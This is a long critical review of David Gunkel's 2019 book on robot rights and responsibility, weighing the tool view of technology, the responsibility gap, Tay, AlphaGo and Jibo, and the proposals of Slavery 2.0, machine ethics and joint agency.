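# David Gunkel's How to Survive a Robot Invasion (2019): rights and responsibility for a general audience

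## What the book is and the view it argues against

*How to Survive a Robot Invasion* (2019) is a short book about who should be held responsible for what robots and artificial intelligence systems do, and whether such machines could have rights. Its author, David J. Gunkel, is a philosopher of technology in the Department of Communication at Northern Illinois University. According to his university profile, he has published 19 books, including two academic books on the same questions, *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018).

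Routledge published the hardback on 14 October 2019 in its Routledge Focus series of short books, with a 2020 copyright date. The text is 78 pages long and has 16 illustrations. Its four chapters are "Introduction", "Default Settings", "The New Normal" and "Responses". Gunkel describes the usual way of thinking about technology, presents machines that don't fit it well, and then compares three ways of responding. Routledge addresses the book to students and researchers of new media and the philosophy of technology, but Gunkel writes for people with no training in philosophy, and chapter 1 opens with films, a thermostat and a phone.

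### A slow invasion

Gunkel opens by claiming that "we are in the midst of a robot invasion", whether people recognise it or not. He argues that machines are taking up positions in the world a few at a time, as people chat with them online, play games with them, work with them and rely on them to manage their digital lives. Science fiction has taught audiences to expect an army of androids that descends from the sky or turns on its human masters. Gunkel likens the real invasion to the fall of Rome, meaning that it is gradual and already under way, so anyone waiting for a dramatic start will miss it.

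Gunkel had been using the line for years. In *Roboethics Lecture in Chicago*, Gunkel (2013) announced a talk with almost the same sentence, and his examples then were machines that build cars, manage retirement savings and match couples. He made the Roman comparison in a radio commentary, *About That Droid Invasion* (2015), where he also borrowed a joke from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the main defender of a position he criticises at length. She holds up her smartphone and tells her audience that these are the droids they're looking for. In April 2016 he spoke on the theme at the University of Virginia under the title *How to Survive the Robot Apocalypse* (IATH, 2016). In November 2019, less than three weeks after the book came out, he discussed it under its "invasion" title at an event in Limerick organised by Lero, the Irish software research centre.

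Gunkel's wording also became milder in other ways. In 2013 he asked when "equal rights for machines" would stop sounding like nonsense, and held that avoiding the subject "could be considered immoral". In 2016 he left out the word "equal" and said only that avoiding the subject "could have significant moral consequences". Throughout, he kept asking when a machine might be responsible for what it does and when people might have to consider giving it rights.

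### What counts as a robot

Gunkel offers several definitions of "robot" and settles on none of them. The word comes from *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about manufactured slaves who rise up against their makers. His brother Josef suggested the word, from *robota*, which means servitude or labour. Čapek's robots were biological creatures in human form. Later writers and film-makers added metal androids such as C-3PO, as well as the dustbin-shaped R2-D2 and HAL 9000, the bodiless computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

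Fiction matters here because both the public and engineers encountered robots in stories before they encountered real ones. Cynthia Breazeal, a pioneer of social robots (robots that interact with people as companions or partners), traces her career to seeing *Star Wars* as a child. The roboticist Alan Winfield calls the influence of fiction a blessing and a curse, because people compare real robots with fictional ones and then ask why robotics has failed.

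Experts don't agree on what a robot is either. Gunkel starts with George Bekey's widely cited definition of a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. The problem is that this definition is very broad. The Nest thermostat senses movement, temperature, humidity and light, infers from a lack of activity that nobody is home, and shuts down the furnace. John Jordan, who wrote an introductory book on robots, asks whether that makes it a robot. Bryson and Winfield, using a similar definition, accept that a smartphone is a domestic robot because it has microphones and sensors that detect when it is tilting or falling. Elsewhere, Winfield also requires a robot to have a body. Gunkel takes this to exclude pure software, including IBM's Watson and DeepMind's Go-playing program, AlphaGo.

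Gunkel concludes that the word "robot" does not refer to a single, rigorously defined kind of thing. Its meaning is "socially negotiated". Engineers, novelists, journalists and politicians all help define it, and the words they choose shape what people expect of the technology and how they experience it.

This loose definition suits the book's argument rather well, because it lets Gunkel treat software and machinery as one phenomenon. Two of his main examples, AlphaGo and the Microsoft chatbot Tay, are not robots on Winfield's stricter definition. Gunkel (2017) concedes that neither has a physical body in *Mind the gap*, an academic article that covers much of the same ground. But the loose definition also leaves open whether one moral answer could fit a thermostat, a Go program and a family robot such as Jibo, and there is little reason to assume that it could.

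### Agents and patients

The book's subtitle, "Rights, Responsibility, and AI", raises two questions that moral philosophers discuss using the terms "moral agent" and "moral patient". A moral agent is someone or something that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. A moral patient is someone or something that others owe duties to and can wrong. A healthy adult is both. A baby is only a patient, because others can wrong it by neglecting it but don't blame it for breaking a cup.

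Responsibility is about whether a machine could be an agent, itself answerable for harm it causes, while rights are about whether it could be a patient, something a person can wrong. Gunkel's *The Machine Question* had already covered agency first and patiency second. As the example of the baby shows, answering one question does not settle the other.

One view, though, settles the questions of both rights and responsibility. If a robot is a tool, it can no more be guilty or a victim than a hammer can. In the slides for a February 2019 talk, *The Other Question*, Gunkel summarizes this view as the position that robots are tools and only human beings have rights and responsibilities. He also cites it as an example of the existing concepts that make robot rights literally unthinkable for many people, so he has to address it before he can make progress on either question.

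### The tool view at its strongest

The book argues against what Gunkel calls the instrumental theory of technology, which holds that every technology is a tool, so some human being is always responsible for what it does. In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel takes his statement of the theory from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

Heidegger's *The Question Concerning Technology* begins with two statements that he thinks everyone knows, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. They belong together because people set ends and find the means to them. This is true however sophisticated the technology is. People build radar stations and hydroelectric plants for their own purposes, just as they build weather vanes and sawmills. Heidegger calls this definition correct, but he doesn't think it goes deep enough, and he warns that regarding technology as neutral blinds people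 to its essence. Gunkel therefore gets a clear statement of the tool view from him, but no real defence of it.

For a defence one has to go to Deborah Johnson, who wrote an early and influential textbook of computer ethics. Johnson, in *Computer systems*, a paper of 2006, argues that computers can never be independent moral agents. She starts from a standard philosophical account of action, on which a piece of behaviour is open to moral judgement only if it meets five conditions:

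1. An agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Johnson grants that a computer can plausibly meet every condition except the one about beliefs, desires and intentions. Her argument rests mainly on the intention to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary, and who each have a gun within reach. Only John shoots, and the difference is that he freely formed an intention to act. She argues that a computer has no such freedom and therefore no such intentions.

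Johnson considers the obvious objection that some neural networks behave in ways their programmers did not foresee and cannot follow, so perhaps they have a freedom of their own. She answers that being unpredictable is not the same as being free in the way people are, because humans and computers are built differently and nobody can know whether their indeterminacy is alike in the respect that matters for morality.

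This part of Johnson's case seems too weak to support its conclusion. If nobody can know, then machine agency is an open question and "never" is too strong. She also concedes that human freedom is itself somewhat mysterious. Her other argument holds up better. She describes a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each, and learns as it goes which technique works fastest. After a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks both are still involved, because the program learns in the way its designer set it to learn and the user chose to release it. Their ignorance means that they took a risk, and people can be held responsible for the risks they take. Anyone who thinks that learning machines leave nobody responsible needs to answer this argument.

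Johnson, however, holds that designer, artefact and user act together, and that all of them deserve moral scrutiny. She rejects the ideas that tools are neutral and that morality concerns only the people who use computers. On her account, a landmine that kills a child years after a war is "far from neutral", because its designer built it to explode under any sufficient weight and soldiers chose where to bury it. Gunkel uses her paper twice in his article, first as a statement of the tool view and later to support spreading responsibility across people and machines. Both uses have a basis in what she wrote. But they suggest that the tool view, as held by its best defender, already contains much of one of the alternatives he later considers.

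An older argument for the tool view comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She held that the machine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing discussed this as "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in his paper on machine intelligence, and Gunkel finds the same argument in present-day philosophers who hold that robots will never do anything except what their programmers wrote. The objection is most convincing for a machine that follows explicit instructions step by step, and harder to defend when a program learns its behaviour from examples. Gunkel uses AlphaGo and Tay as examples of such programs.

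On the tool view, Gunkel explains in the article, blaming a robot is both a logical and a moral mistake. It is a logical mistake because it treats an object under human control as an agent, and a moral one because it gives people an excuse. For the moral point, he draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who described the computer as a scapegoat. Her examples are ordinary: a bank clerk blames the computer for an error, a ticket agent blames it for a lost booking, and a student blames it for a late essay. Once everyone has accepted the computer as the explanation, they stop asking what any person did, and nobody answers for the damage.

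One of these two charges could fail while the other still held. If some future machine really were an agent, blaming it would involve no mistake in logic, but its makers could still use it to avoid blame. The worry about excuses is therefore the more durable part of the tool view. It gives people a reason to keep looking for a blameworthy human, though it cannot prove that one exists in every case.

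Johnson has a related worry, which applies to Gunkel's title. She argues that describing machines as independent agents separates them from the people who make and deploy them, and encourages the belief that technology develops by its own logic and nobody can steer it. An "invasion" sounds like something that happens to a population, but people design, sell, buy and switch on every robot in it. Gunkel does want readers to take an active part in shaping what comes, and chapter 1 lists that among the book's aims, but the image of an invasion works against that aim.

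### From the article to the book

In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel rejects the tool view only in part. He accepts that it has worked well for over 2,500 years and that lawnmowers and corkscrews will remain tools, but he argues that it has limits and that some recent machines lie beyond them. The article and the book both start from what he calls "default settings" and share much of their structure.

| | *Mind the gap* (2017) | The book (2019) |
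|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Default settings | Default settings |
| Challenges to the tool view | Autonomous technology; machine learning; social robots | Natural language processing; machine learning; social robots |
| Responses | Instrumentalism 2.0; machine ethics; hybrid responsibility | Slavery 2.0; machine ethics; joint agency |

The article's first challenge, which is its most theoretical, draws on Karl Marx's idea that a machine differs in kind from a tool because it replaces the worker rather than the tool in the worker's hand. A self-driving car, for example, replaces the driver and leaves the car much as it was. US regulators came close to endorsing this view in February 2016, when they wrote to Google that they would treat its self-driving system as the vehicle's driver. In the book, chapter 3 opens with language instead, with sections on the imitation game (Turing's test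 of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) and on chatbots. Many more people have talked to a chatbot than have read Marx on machinery, so this is probably the better choice for a general audience.

The book also gives more space to rights than the article, which is almost entirely about responsibility. Half of the book's second chapter, under the heading "The Right(s) Stuff", is about what a thing would need in order to have rights.

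The book also uses new labels. "Hybrid responsibility" becomes "joint agency", which is a small change because both mean sharing responsibility across a network of people, organisations and machines. "Slavery 2.0" is a bigger change. In the article, Gunkel uses the phrase for a drawback of treating all robots as tools, which is that it creates a new class of servants, and the slides of February 2019 still list it as a drawback. By October it had become the name of the position itself, so readers of the book learn the position by a name that was first used to criticise it. Bryson has little reason to object to the word, since she called her own 2010 paper "Robots Should Be Slaves", but the article had a more neutral name for her proposal, which matters to a reader who wants to weigh it fairly.

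## The book's examples: chatbots, AlphaGo, Tay and Jibo

In chapter 3, "The New Normal", Gunkel presents programs that use language, programs that learn, and social robots as machines that fit the tool view badly. A learning program makes it harder to say which human is responsible for an outcome, while a robot sold as a companion makes it harder to treat a machine as a mere thing. A program that talks can have either effect, depending on how it works.

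### Programs that talk

The chapter begins with the imitation game, which Alan Turing described in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing starts from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

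He offered this to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss. The answer depends on what people mean by "machine" and "think", and relying on common usage would be like settling the question with an opinion poll. Researchers can, however, test whether a machine can hold a conversation. Some critics said that a machine might talk well and still have no thoughts or feelings. Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly either, and that people get by on the polite assumption that others think.

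Still, a test of behaviour does little by itself to undermine the tool view, because a tool can be very good at producing conversation. One example is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning a user's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in it, including his own secretary, who had watched him build it. Their reaction showed how readily people treat a talking program as a listener. But Weizenbaum had written the rules himself, so Lovelace's objection that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do applies in full, and he was clearly responsible for ELIZA's output.

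Recent chatbots are harder for the tool view to handle. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had interrogators talk to a person and a program at once for five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona, compared with 23% for ELIZA. GPT-4.5 learned to write from a huge body of text and has no script that anyone could read in advance. This raises a problem about responsibility, which Gunkel develops through two older learning programs.

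### AlphaGo

AlphaGo is a program that the company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It combines a tree search with a set of neural networks. The search explores promising continuations from the current position and keeps count of how they turn out. Programmers supplied no list of good moves; the networks first learned from the games of human experts, and then improved through games the program played against itself, with training that reinforced whatever led to wins.

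In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Bernacchi (2016), in *Man versus machine. What happens when robots think like humans?*, thought this more significant than IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because Deep Blue had relied on brute-force calculation.

Gunkel's key evidence in *Mind the gap* is a statement by Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators. Graepel said that his team made the data sets and the training algorithms but had no idea what moves would result, and that the moves were "out of our hands". Gunkel then asks who beat Lee. If AlphaGo is just a tool, the credit belongs to the people at DeepMind. But most press reports credited AlphaGo, and a ranking site listed it as the second-best player in the world.

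The press reports are weak evidence. Sports pages credit horses with winning races, and nobody concludes that the trainers did nothing. Graepel's statement is better evidence, but the only thing he could not foresee was which move would come next. He knew it would be a legal Go move, selected because it seemed likely to help win, since his team had built the program for that purpose. AlphaGo also raises a question about credit rather than blame, because DeepMind got the result it wanted and nobody was hurt.

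### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on 23 March 2016. The company had built it from anonymised public data, and Fortune (2016) reported that it was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it. It would also record conversations to adapt its replies to particular users. Within a day it was posting racist messages on Twitter. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it first parroted what users wrote and later generated such material itself. Microsoft took it offline.

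Gunkel asks who was responsible for Tay's tweets and considers four candidates. The first is the programmers, because on the tool view, responsibility lies with the people who designed the system. But they did not set out to build a racist program, and Tay picked up the behaviour from the people it talked to.

Tay's users are the next candidates for responsibility, and Microsoft initially blamed them. On 24 March a spokesperson told news organisations that Tay had gone wrong because of "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse its commenting skills. Gunkel describes this as damage control that blames the victim. He has a point about the motive. Users who deliberately fed slurs to a chatbot still did something wrong, but their guilt doesn't clear the company that gave them the opportunity.

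Microsoft changed its position the next day. Peter Lee, the head of its research division, publicly apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" and wrote that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Gunkel finds the apology unsatisfying. As he reads it, Microsoft accepted responsibility for failing to foresee the problem but not for the tweets themselves.

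That leaves Tay, which Lee's wording implies was the source of the offensive material. Gunkel jokes that Microsoft acted like a parent who apologises for a daughter's behaviour and puts her in a time out.

In the article, Gunkel writes that holding either AlphaGo or Tay solely accountable "would be going too far", and that neither is a moral agent, at least not yet. He bases this on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who connected responsibility with the ability to respond. Anyone can ask AlphaGo why it made a particular move against Lee, but it cannot answer, so the programmers and human observers had to explain its moves.

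This reason works much better for AlphaGo than for Tay, which replied to people. Current chatbots will produce an explanation of almost any output on request. So the ability to respond has to mean more than producing an answer in words, and Gunkel's article does not say what else it requires. He claims only that the two programs show that the usual way of assigning responsibility has become difficult to apply, even though there is no new party to hold responsible instead.

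### The responsibility gap

Gunkel's name for this trouble comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias's argument can be set out in steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
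3. A learning machine can change its own rules while it is running, in response to surroundings that its makers cannot predict. If it uses a neural network, they can't inspect what it has learned either.
4. So there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control.
5. Therefore, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, she misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and it isn't a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. He thinks society won't give up such machines, since simpler programs can't do the same jobs. Tay fits his argument more closely than AlphaGo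 does, because Microsoft designed it to keep learning from the public after its release.

In a footnote, however, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", though his critics consider it almost the entire issue.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out. She can't control it or predict its behaviour with any precision, and she makes no effort to find out what might go wrong. It injures bystanders. Königs argues that she is obviously to blame and that the vehicle's autonomy doesn't excuse her. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He asks his opponents to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause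 harm, but is blameless because the machine is autonomous. He leaves open whether such cases exist, but thinks nobody has specified them and that there is little reason to believe in them until someone does.

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, dispute the first premise. Suppose a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold her responsible because she knew the risk and decided to drive. On their account, responsibility requires a causal link to the outcome, the capacity to weigh up a decision, and knowledge of what might follow, but not control once events are under way. The knowledge can be fairly general. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't say when or where it will kill a civilian, but should know that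 it might. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap may remain where the consequences really are unforeseeable.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that the gap exists. He argues that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technologies. That may well be true of how people hold each other responsible, but they can extend the practice unfairly, which was Matthias's original worry. The argument about known risks answers that worry better because it explains why holding a developer responsible can be fair.

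On that argument, an unforeseeable output does not excuse the people who chose to release the system if they could foresee the general kind of harm. Microsoft couldn't have predicted any particular tweet, but it could have foreseen that some strangers on Twitter would teach abuse to a program that learned from them. Lee nearly admits this in his apology. The same reasoning applies to Johnson's example of the worm-planting program, whose designer and user took a risk by not knowing what it would do. It also makes Gunkel's complaint that Microsoft answered only for its failure to anticipate much weaker, since people normally answer for unintended harm in this way, as a dog's owner does for leaving the gate open when the dog gets out and bites someone.

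Tay therefore doesn't illustrate a responsibility gap well, though it does show a company trying several ways to avoid blame. A better example would be a kind of harm that even a careful developer could not have foreseen. Ordinary machines cause such harms too. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. If learning machines only produce more accidents like that one, they enlarge a familiar problem, which the tool view can handle about as well as before.

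Philosophers also disagree about whether a gap would matter. Königs thinks it would be fairly harmless, because careless people would remain blameworthy and so would still have a reason to take care. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no sense, given what the two words mean. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes something more radical, splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Some such division could help in a case like Tay's, because Microsoft could have known roughly what might go wrong while having little control over each tweet.

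### Jibo

The Jibo example shifts the subject from who is to blame to what people might owe a machine. Jibo was a small tabletop robot that Cynthia Breazeal introduced in July 2014 in a video meant to attract advance orders. The video presents a car, a house and a toothbrush as "your things", and the people in a family photograph as the things that matter. It describes Jibo as "the world's first family robot" and places it "somewhere in between".

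Gunkel connects this with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's distinction between "who" and "what". A car is a "what", and its exhaust fumes matter only because they harm people. Each family member is a "who", to whom others have duties. The tool view has only these two categories, and Gunkel argues that Jibo fits neither. He compares it to the family dog, which also has an ambiguous place in the household. He is as cautious here as he is about AlphaGo and Tay, writing that social robots are not currently considered moral agents or moral patients, and that a robot with moral status equal to a human being's remains a topic for science fiction.

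An obvious weakness of the comparison with the dog is that a dog can feel pain. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist Gunkel cites in support, thinks people project feelings and motives onto robots that the machines don't necessarily have. The video is also an advertisement, so it is good evidence of how Breazeal's company wanted customers to see Jibo, but it can't show that Jibo occupied a place between things and people.

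Jibo's maker took more than $3 million in advance orders but only began shipping in 2017, at $899, by which time cheaper smart speakers from Amazon and Google could do much of what Jibo did. In 2018 the company laid off most of its staff and sold its assets. In March 2019, seven months before Gunkel's book came out, Jibo robots began telling their owners in a farewell message that their servers would soon be switched off. Some owners told journalists that they were grieving. This supports Gunkel's claim that people don't treat such a robot like a toothbrush, but the shutdown also supports the tool view, because Jibo was a product all along and its fate depended on business decisions in which neither the robot nor the family had any say.

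### Experiments on how people respond

Gunkel cites three pieces of research, not just an advertisement, to show that people respond socially and emotionally to machines, whatever they know about how the machines work.

The oldest is *The Media Equation* (1996), in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass reported a long series of small laboratory experiments. They took findings about how people treat each other and replaced one of the people with a computer. In an experiment on politeness, participants worked through a lesson on a computer and then rated the computer's performance. Some answered on the same computer, and others on a different computer or a paper form. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more kindly, much as people are kinder about someone to their face. Participants in this line of research typically denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

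Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013) showed about 40 people videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. In one video a person treats it affectionately, and in the other a person hits and chokes it. The violent video produced more physiological arousal and more negative feelings, and participants expressed pity for the robot. Participants who had played with a Pleo beforehand reacted no differently.

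Yutaka Suzuki and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain activity of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of one brain response was larger for the painful pictures, whether the hand was human or robotic. The earlier part increased for human pain but not for robot pain, although the difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance. Gunkel cites the study as evidence that people can empathise with simulated robot pain. The study also suggests, from a very small sample, that this empathy may be weaker or slower than empathy with human pain.

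Evelien Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original politeness experiment and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were a person. She suggests that the effect may exist only for technology that is still new to people. Her result, published after Gunkel's book, doesn't apply to the two robot studies, which used different methods. But if social responses fade as a machine becomes familiar, the in-between place Gunkel gives Jibo might be temporary, and people could come to see robots as things, like the toothbrush.

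More recent evidence also shows that people can respond to a machine without believing that it has feelings. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a chimpanzee and a corporation. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. They rated mistreating each of the AI systems as more wrong than mistreating the rock but less wrong than mistreating the ant. Among the AI systems, they rated mistreating Jennie, a robot dog, as the most wrong.

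These ratings seem to conflict with the pity for Pleo, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Suzuki recorded reactions as they happened, while Ladak and colleagues collected considered opinions about machines that participants saw only in a picture. Contact with a machine may also change those opinions. In an earlier study that Ladak and colleagues mention, people rated ChatGPT higher for both agency and experience after reading its answers to three short prompts.

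None of these researchers examined whether a machine feels anything, and they could not have found out with the methods they used. A person's pulse would rise just as much if Pleo felt nothing, so the experiments are not evidence that robots suffer. This doesn't undermine Gunkel's narrower claim that social robots don't fit people's existing categories, because that claim is also about people. Whether people's responses could justify duties to a robot without evidence that it suffers is a separate philosophical question.

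The same caution applies to blame. Participants in the study by Ladak and colleagues rated Tesla's self-driving system about as high in moral agency as a chimpanzee, above every other AI system but below a corporation. Their willingness to hold the car responsible doesn't make it a moral agent. But Ladak and colleagues warn that if people see an AI system as responsible for harm, its developers may escape some of the blame.

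## Three answers to who is responsible for what a robot does

Suppose a driverless taxi enters a lane closed by a road crew and hits a worker. Nobody is at the wheel, and the passenger cannot take over. Gunkel reports in *Mind the gap* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, considered who drives such a car in a 2016 letter to Google. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, no occupant is its driver, and it preferred to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This made it easier to apply existing vehicle rules to driverless cars, but it left open who should answer to the injured worker.

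In chapter 4 of the book, Gunkel compares three answers. People can treat the taxi as a tool and hold its makers and owners responsible (Slavery 2.0), build machines that follow moral rules and hold them partly accountable (machine ethics), or share responsibility across everyone and everything involved (joint agency). The chapter has headings for the advantages and disadvantages of each. In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel does not choose between them.

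### Slavery 2.0

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, not as companions. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", and she thinks having servants is good only if nobody is dehumanised. Three years later, in her conference slides *Ethics panel*, she used the milder wording "Robots are servants we own".

Her main reason is that people determine robots' goals and behavior, either directly or by choosing how the robots will learn. Responsibility should therefore work as it does for any other tool. The operator is normally at fault for the damage but can sue the manufacturer if the machine was badly made. Bryson compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where US soldiers abused detainees. Some of the privates may have been culpable, but she places ultimate responsibility with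 the chain of command that created the conditions they worked in.

She also gives an everyday example. At six on a Sunday morning, a train fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed railway station. Nobody is there to apologise or to find a taxi so the passenger can still catch a flight. The railway has saved a salary, but it has lowered the standard of service it answers for, from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do on a budget the railway set.

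In the taxi case, Bryson's approach makes the company that runs the fleet responsible, along with the software's maker if the software was defective. Gunkel sees this clarity as an advantage and adds that the approach fits existing law, which has rules on defective products and professional malpractice.

Gunkel's first objection in the article is that making developers answer for everything a learning machine does, including what they never intended, might make them too cautious and hold back innovation. This worry applies most clearly to strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. His example is not very persuasive, though. He suggests that Microsoft might have hesitated to release Tay, but little would have been lost without it, and he concedes that such caution could be a good thing, as it is in the testing of medicines. To support the objection, he would need evidence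 that strict liability would deprive people of machines worth having.

Gunkel's other objection is that keeping robot servants might harm people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had pointed out that nobody feels moral concern for a refrigerator that works day and night, but he thought robots with emotions, which people empathise with, would be different. Gunkel replies that people already get attached to machines with no more emotion than a refrigerator. US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and battlefield promotions to their units' PackBots, small tracked robots used in bomb disposal. They mourned robots that were destroyed, and some risked their lives to protect one. Gunkel borrows an argument from Immanuel Kant, who held that cruelty to animals is wrong because of its effect on other human beings. He argues that treating sociable machines as mere instruments could likewise harm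 society, whether or not the machines feel anything.

The soldiers were protective of their PackBots, and nothing in the example suggests that owning a machine made anybody crueller. If anything, the example supports Bryson, because a soldier who risks his life for a replaceable machine is making the kind of mistake she wants to prevent.

Bryson had answered much of this in advance. She holds that builders have a duty to make robots to which their owners owe nothing. Builders should mass-produce robots' bodies and back up their memories elsewhere, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. They should avoid human shapes where they can, and should not make robots that suffer. She does not want to stop people from naming or petting their robots, and she accepts that attachment to one may do some isolated people good. But she wants most people to know that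 robots are machines, and not to give them time and money that would be better spent on human beings.

This is a good answer to Brooks, because builders who followed it would not create the machines he worries about. It is a weaker answer to Kant's argument, which is about the owner's character and would apply even if the robot felt nothing. Bryson could reply that a person who knows a robot is a machine is no more corrupted by kicking it than by kicking a car. But soldiers grew attached to PackBots even though they look nothing like people, so careful design may not be enough to keep people mindful that a robot is a machine.

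Gunkel returned to the subject in *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023). Roman law treated a slave as more than a thing but less than a full person, and some writers have proposed a similar status for robots. Gunkel thinks this would create worse problems than it solves. Wang (2026), in *该不该给AI发身份证* ("Should AI Be Issued with an Identity Card?"), explains Gunkel's concern that an in-between status might be a step towards rights but might also make oppression permanent. Wang gives the example of the US Constitution of 1787, which counted enslaved people as three-fifths of a person.

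That argument works better against people who want to revive slave law than against Bryson, who classifies robots entirely as things. Her use of the word "slave" is harder to defend, and Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk consider the comparison an insult to people who were enslaved.

### Machine ethics

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen predicted that a computer acting without human oversight would one day cause a catastrophe. They concluded that engineers should build machines that can respond to moral considerations. Wallach calls such machines "functionally moral", meaning that they can make ethical decisions with little or no understanding of what they are doing. Engineers can therefore build them without first settling whether a machine could be conscious. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson go further and suggest that computers might follow an ethical theory better than most people do, because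 people reason inconsistently and struggle to keep track of everything relevant to a decision.

For the taxi, this might mean software that puts the safety of people on the road above arriving on time, and slows down when it can't interpret the signs. Few people would object to that, and Bryson wouldn't either, since she wants machines to operate within limits that people set. Holding the taxi itself partly accountable when it goes wrong is the controversial step.

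Gunkel supports that step by comparing robots to companies. Companies such as Google and IBM are legal persons, although nobody thinks they are conscious. The law treats them as persons because doing so is useful, and it could do the same for robots. On this view, the law can decide whether to make robots legal persons by considering whether it would be useful, without first establishing whether robots are conscious.

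Its usefulness is doubtful, however, because a taxi, unlike a company, has no money to lose. The injured worker might blame the taxi and still get nothing from it. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews research on whether people want to punish AI. In studies by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, participants wanted to punish AI systems that caused harm. But most were unwilling to let the systems have assets or independence, which Lima and colleagues consider necessary for punishment, and they doubted that punishment would work as retribution or as a deterrent.

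Gunkel's own objections in the article are mostly about what kind of agent a rule-following machine would be. The computer scientist Terry Winograd warned of a "bureaucracy of mind", in which people behave like a clerk who just follows the rules and takes no responsibility for the result. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that functional morality would produce "psychopathic robots", which would follow moral rules without fear, compassion or care. They could look moral without being able to tell what is valuable. By contrast, Ronald Arkin, who designed a rule-based "conscience" for military robots, thinks a robot's lack of emotional involvement might make it behave more ethically than a soldier.

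Coeckelbergh may be right that such a robot is not a moral agent, but Wallach had more or less conceded this by calling it only functionally moral. A lack of compassion doesn't rule out legal personhood either, since companies are legal persons and feel no compassion. Winograd's point matters more in practice, because a machine can apply its priorities correctly and still do the wrong thing in a situation its designers did not imagine.

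### Joint agency

Gunkel's third response draws mainly on F. Allan Hanson, who proposes that the agent behind an action is often a combination of people and things, and that moral responsibility belongs to the combination. Hanson calls this "extended agency". He thinks it would be unwise for now to call robots responsible in their own right. He hopes that people who see themselves as acting together with others, and with technology, will care more about everyone's well-being. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology, similarly treats ethics as a matter of "human-technological associations".

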